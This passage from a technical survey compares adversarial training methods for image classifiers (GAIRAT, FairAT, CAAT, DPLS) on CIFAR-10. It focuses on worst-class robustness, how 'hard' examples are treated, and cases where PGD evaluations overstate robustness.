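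Compared with PGD training, GAIRAT lowers the worst-class robust error by 1.9 points and the average error of the other nine classes by 3.9, so the gap between the weakest class and the others widens. Friendly Adversarial Training improves clean accuracy but makes the weakest class 2.0 points worse under attack. Wei et al. and Medi et al. also found that Friendly Adversarial Training left the weakest class slightly less robust than PGD training did.

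Sun and colleagues attribute the limited gains to neglect of target classes, the wrong classes that attacks push images into. But TRADES doesn't account for them either, and with β = 6 its worst-class robust error is 5.5 points lower than GAIRAT's. On every other measure in the table, GAIRAT is closer to TRADES with β = 6 than to PGD training. GAIRAT's weights seem to act mainly like a stronger robustness penalty, but with less benefit to the weakest class.

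### Why GAIRAT's robustness shrinks under a stronger attack

Even those gains may be too high, because PGD overstates GAIRAT's robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's output scores by 10 before computing the attack's gradient. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so it affects only the search for a perturbation. They did this for PGD-20 and for a longer attack with 40 steps and five random starts. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network. The figures for the attacks without this scaling come from the methods' own papers.

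| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scaled | Longer attack | Longer attack, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 | 50.0 |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 46.8 | 68.6 | 45.8 | 69.3 |
| GAIRAT | 53.8 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 43.3 |

Scaling makes the attack weaker against the first two methods and much stronger against GAIRAT. GAIRAT leads PGD training by 7.0 points under plain PGD-20 but trails it by 2.8 points when each network is tested against its most damaging attack. Extra steps alone do not reveal the problem, since even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

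Uneven weights can produce this effect by making the network less confident. Suppose a two-class network classifies 80% of attacked training images correctly and always gives its chosen class the same probability. With equal weights, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when that probability is 0.80. If each correctly classified image counts a quarter as much as each misclassified one, the two groups have equal total weight, and the loss is lowest at 0.50. GAIRAT reduces the weight of images that are still classified correctly after its attack by far more than a factor of four.

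Low confidence then misdirects PGD. Suppose an image of a cat has a score of 1.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. The network gives cat a probability of 0.21 and dog 0.17. The attack's gradient lowers the score for cat and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so 78% of the increase goes to the eight classes with the lowest scores. If the scores are multiplied by 10 first, more than 99% goes to dog, the class most likely to overtake cat.

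HAM similarly pushes models towards low confidence. Its worst-class results under PGD-20 are much better than GAIRAT's, but they have not been tested against a scaled attack.

### FairAT and new versions of hard images

Fair Adversarial Training (FairAT), proposed by Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, uses data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of an image, such as cropped or partly masked ones. It adds three things to ordinary adversarial training:

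1. During training, it measures how uncertain the network is about each example.
2. It treats the examples with higher cross-entropy as hard.
3. It augments the hard examples to make them more varied, and keeps updating the selection as the network changes.

FairAT builds on the observations that classes with low robustness contain examples about which robust networks are uncertain, and that more varied hard examples narrow the robustness gap between classes. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues report gains of 2.13 points in average robustness and 4.50 points in worst-class robustness. If the same class was weakest before and after, the other nine gained about 1.9 points on average, so FairAT did not narrow the gap by making them less robust overall.

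Augmentation avoids one weakness of example weights. Giving a difficult cat picture more weight makes the network more likely to memorise it, while training on varied versions of the picture makes memorisation harder. FairAT's gains may therefore come as much from the added variety as from the choice of examples. Comparing FairAT with the same amount of augmentation on randomly chosen images would separate the two effects. Augmentation also requires extra computation, and Frontiers Journals' *Fair Adversarial Training by Identifying and Augmenting Hard Examples* (2025), a notice about the paper, lists reducing the computation needed for training as a goal for future research.

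Selecting images by uncertainty can give different results from selecting them by cross-entropy loss. If a network gives a cat picture a probability of 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for dog, the loss is 3.0, but the uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the two probabilities, is 0.20. For a picture at 0.50 and 0.50, the loss and entropy are both 0.69. Selecting by loss favours the first picture, which may be mislabelled or unrecognisable, while selecting by entropy favours the second, which lies on the decision boundary.

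### Moving some images away from the boundary

An anti-adversary is an image altered to lower the loss rather than raise it, within the same kind of budget as an adversarial example. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023) proposes CAAT, which mixes the two and uses a small network to set how much of each to use for every image.

Their theory extends Xu and colleagues' model of two Gaussian classes. Attacking the hard class moves its training points towards the boundary, and an anti-adversarial change moves the easy class's points away from it. Both changes shift the learned boundary towards the easy class. In the two-dimensional example used for FRL, attacking both classes with a budget of 0.5 gives robust errors of 4.7% for the hard class and 3.1% for the easy one. Replacing the easy class's attack with an anti-adversarial change of the same size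 overcorrects, lowering the hard class's error to 1.1% but raising the easy class's to 15.5%.

Anti-adversaries can also help when labels are wrong. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", an ordinary attack makes it look even less like a cat, so the network has to distort its decision boundary further to fit the label. An anti-adversary makes the picture look more like a cat, which reduces this distortion.

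For an image x with label y, CAAT minimises

$$\alpha_x\Big[\ell\big(h_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x^{\text{adv}})\big)\Big]+\beta_x\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x^{\text{anti}}),y\big),\qquad \alpha_x+\beta_x=1$$

The first part is essentially the TRADES loss. The small network sets αₓ and βₓ from six quantities: the image's loss, margin, gradient size and prediction entropy, the share of training images in its class, and the average loss of that class. Meta-learning trains this network by simulating one update of the classifier, measuring the result on a separate set of 300 correctly labelled images per class, and changing the weighting to improve that result.

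One version of CAAT also varies the perturbation budget by image, increasing it with the size of the loss gradient. Another uses FRL's Remargin budgets. Both keep FRL's constraints on class errors, so CAAT combines class-wise and example-level training, and its results cannot show that example-level training should replace class-wise training.

On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, Zhou and colleagues report a worst-class robust error of 48.1% with image-specific budgets and 44.4% with Remargin budgets, compared with 69.5% for the best version of FRL. The average robust errors are 28.6% and 29.3% respectively, or about 71% robust accuracy. That looks extraordinarily high, given that a larger network trained with a million extra images reached only 61.0% under AutoAttack. CAAT's figures come from a ten-step attack, which may greatly overstate its robustness.

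The baseline results also may not be comparable with each other. TRADES with β = 6 has an average robust error of 49.3% with correct labels but 37.4% when a fifth of the labels are replaced with wrong ones. Wrong labels should not reduce the error by 12 points, and the figure for correct labels comes from Xu and colleagues' paper, so the experiments with wrong labels probably used a different training or test procedure. CAAT's lead over TRADES is 8.9 points with wrong labels, less than half its 20.7-point lead with correct labels.

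In the ablation, average robust error falls from 57.6% with one direction and one budget for all images to 28.7% with both directions, and is 29.3% when the budgets vary too. These results seem to show that direction matters and budgets do not, but the 57.6% starting point may also come from the earlier paper, because all three average errors in that setting match those of FRL's Reweight to the decimal.

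### Hard images that networks can only memorise

CAAT's treatment of wrong labels already departs from the idea that hard images should have more influence. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee and colleagues, from the same group as DAFA, go further by arguing that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. They measure an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies it during training.

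One of their theorems compares an easy and a hard image in a linear classifier. The size of an image's gradient depends on its distance d from the boundary through sigmoid(−d), and an attack shortens that distance by ε. With distances of 4 and 0.5 and ε = 1, the attack raises sigmoid(−d) from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy image and from 0.38 to 0.62 for the hard one. According to the theorem, the attack widens the difference in difficulty for any ε below the average of the two distances.

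Two further theorems concern the effect of adding hard images to the training set. In this model, each normal image has a feature that survives attacks. Hard images lack it, but each has a feature that identifies it in training and does not help with new images. Training on m normal and n hard images gives a robust accuracy on new normal images of

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(\eta-\epsilon+bs\big)+\Phi\big(\eta-\epsilon-bs\big)\Big],\qquad s=\sqrt{1+n^2/m^2}$$

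where η is the strength of the reliable feature and b is the classifier's constant term. Accuracy falls as n grows, and the theorems give the same result for new hard images. With η = 2, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, it drops from 81.2% without hard images to 78.6% with equal numbers of both.

The proof assumes that the constant b is not zero. But the two classes in the model are equally common and mirror images of each other, so there is no reason for b to be anything other than zero. At b = 0, accuracy is 84.1% however many hard images there are. The theorems therefore describe harm from a badly placed boundary, and the experiments are better evidence against favouring hard examples.

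In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6 | 19.9 | 8.7 |

The hard images are almost as useful as the easy ones in ordinary training, but a network adversarially trained on them has robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing.

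Another experiment changed only the 5,000 hardest images in the full training set. Giving them random labels lowered robust accuracy from 46.1% to 45.7%, so their correct labels contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing the images instead raised robust accuracy to 48.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3% with random labels and to 86.0% with removal.

When these images stayed in the training set with their own labels, the network eventually classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack. When Lee and colleagues left them out, it classified none of them correctly. The zero is weaker evidence of memorisation than the 100%, because it is partly a result of selecting images that networks keep getting wrong. The timing of the improvement also suggests memorisation. After the cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy rose on the hard training images and fell on the test set,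 while accuracy on the easy training images stayed the same.

### Does pruning help weak classes?

Removing the 10,000 hardest images also raised average robust accuracy, but the hardest images come disproportionately from the weak classes, so Lee and colleagues also tried removing the same number from each class. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth overall raised average robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, while removing the 500 hardest images from each class raised it only to 54.2%. Removing the hardest images regardless of class also worked better under three other measures of difficulty.

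This matters for fairness because unbalanced removal works like a lower class weight for cats and other weak classes. Some of the average gain may come from giving more of the input space to their stronger neighbours, which is the opposite of what class-wise regularization is meant to do. The differences are only a few tenths of a point, and the worst-class accuracies that could test this explanation are missing.

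### Label smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Pruning also requires a cut-off. Removing up to about 20% of the images helped on CIFAR-10, but further removal reduced the gain, and the best cut-off changed with the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues propose difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) instead. If S is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, its label gives the true class a probability of

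$$1-(1-\lambda)S$$

and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps an ordinary label, an image of difficulty 0.5 gets 0.75, and the hardest gets 0.50. DPLS measures difficulty on clean images for 90 epochs and then changes the labels, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate. The network has less reason to memorise a hard image when its target is only 50% confidence.

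Lee and colleagues also present a theorem that the best smoothing is proportional to difficulty. Its proof minimises an expression that is linear in each image's label probability, which can range from 0.5 to 1. Such an expression is smallest at one of these limits. The proof therefore supports either leaving a label alone or smoothing it completely, and the case for gradual smoothing is empirical.

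With a WRN-28-10 and PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive auto attack from 51.8% to 54.0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Smoothing every label by DPLS's average amount gave 52.0%. Lowering the loss weight of hard images according to the same difficulty scores gave 53.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Example weights can therefore improve average robustness when they give hard examples less weight, the opposite of what GAIRAT does.

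PGD can also overstate the robustness of models trained with label smoothing. On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under adaptive auto attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles gradient masking.

To check whether easy classes get all the benefit, they split CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (the vehicles and horses) and five hard ones (the other animals). The table gives percentage accuracy under adaptive auto attack. The easy-class figures for TRADES are calculated from the overall and hard-class averages.

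| Training method | Five easy classes | Five hard classes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| PGD training, DPLS | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| TRADES | 68.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES, DPLS | 70.2 | 40.2 |

Both groups improve with both training methods. The gap between them narrows by 2.4 points with PGD training and widens by 0.9 points with TRADES. An average over five classes could still hide a loss for cats, so the table does not show that DPLS protects the weakest class.

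Zhao and colleagues' work on per-class label softening suggests the opposite, because sharper labels for hard classes improved the two weakest classes. Both findings could hold if cat images in general benefit from sharp labels but a minority of memorised ones benefit from soft labels.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the different ways of choosing hard images.

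| Method | An image is hard if | Period measured | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | few attack steps change the answer | current batch | more weight |
| HAM | it fails within the first few attack steps | current batch | kept, while easy images are dropped |
| FairAT | its cross-entropy is high | updated during training | more varied copies |
| DPLS | the network often misclassifies it | first 90 epochs | softer label |

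A network might classify one cat picture correctly without an attack in 80 of 90 epochs, though two attack steps are enough to change its prediction. It might misclassify another cat picture in 85 of the 90 epochs, even without an attack. GAIRAT would give the two pictures almost identical weights, 0.998 and 1.000. If difficulty runs from 0 for no errors to 1 for errors in all 90 epochs, DPLS would give the cat class a probability of 0.94 in the first picture's label and 0.53 in the second's.

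For pictures like the first, there is little conflict. By the preprint's figures, HAM treats about 46% of the training images as hard. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy began to fall once pruning went beyond the hardest 20%. So more than half of HAM's hard images must lie outside that 20%, and training on them can be useful even if the hardest 20% are harmful.

The conflict is real for images like the second. GAIRAT gives them its highest weight, although its paper mentions the option of discarding images far on the wrong side of the boundary. HAM may give them less weight than other hard images, but it keeps them in training while dropping the easy ones. Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that this harms average robustness. Whether it also harms the weakest class is still open, because these images include many of that class's own training examples.
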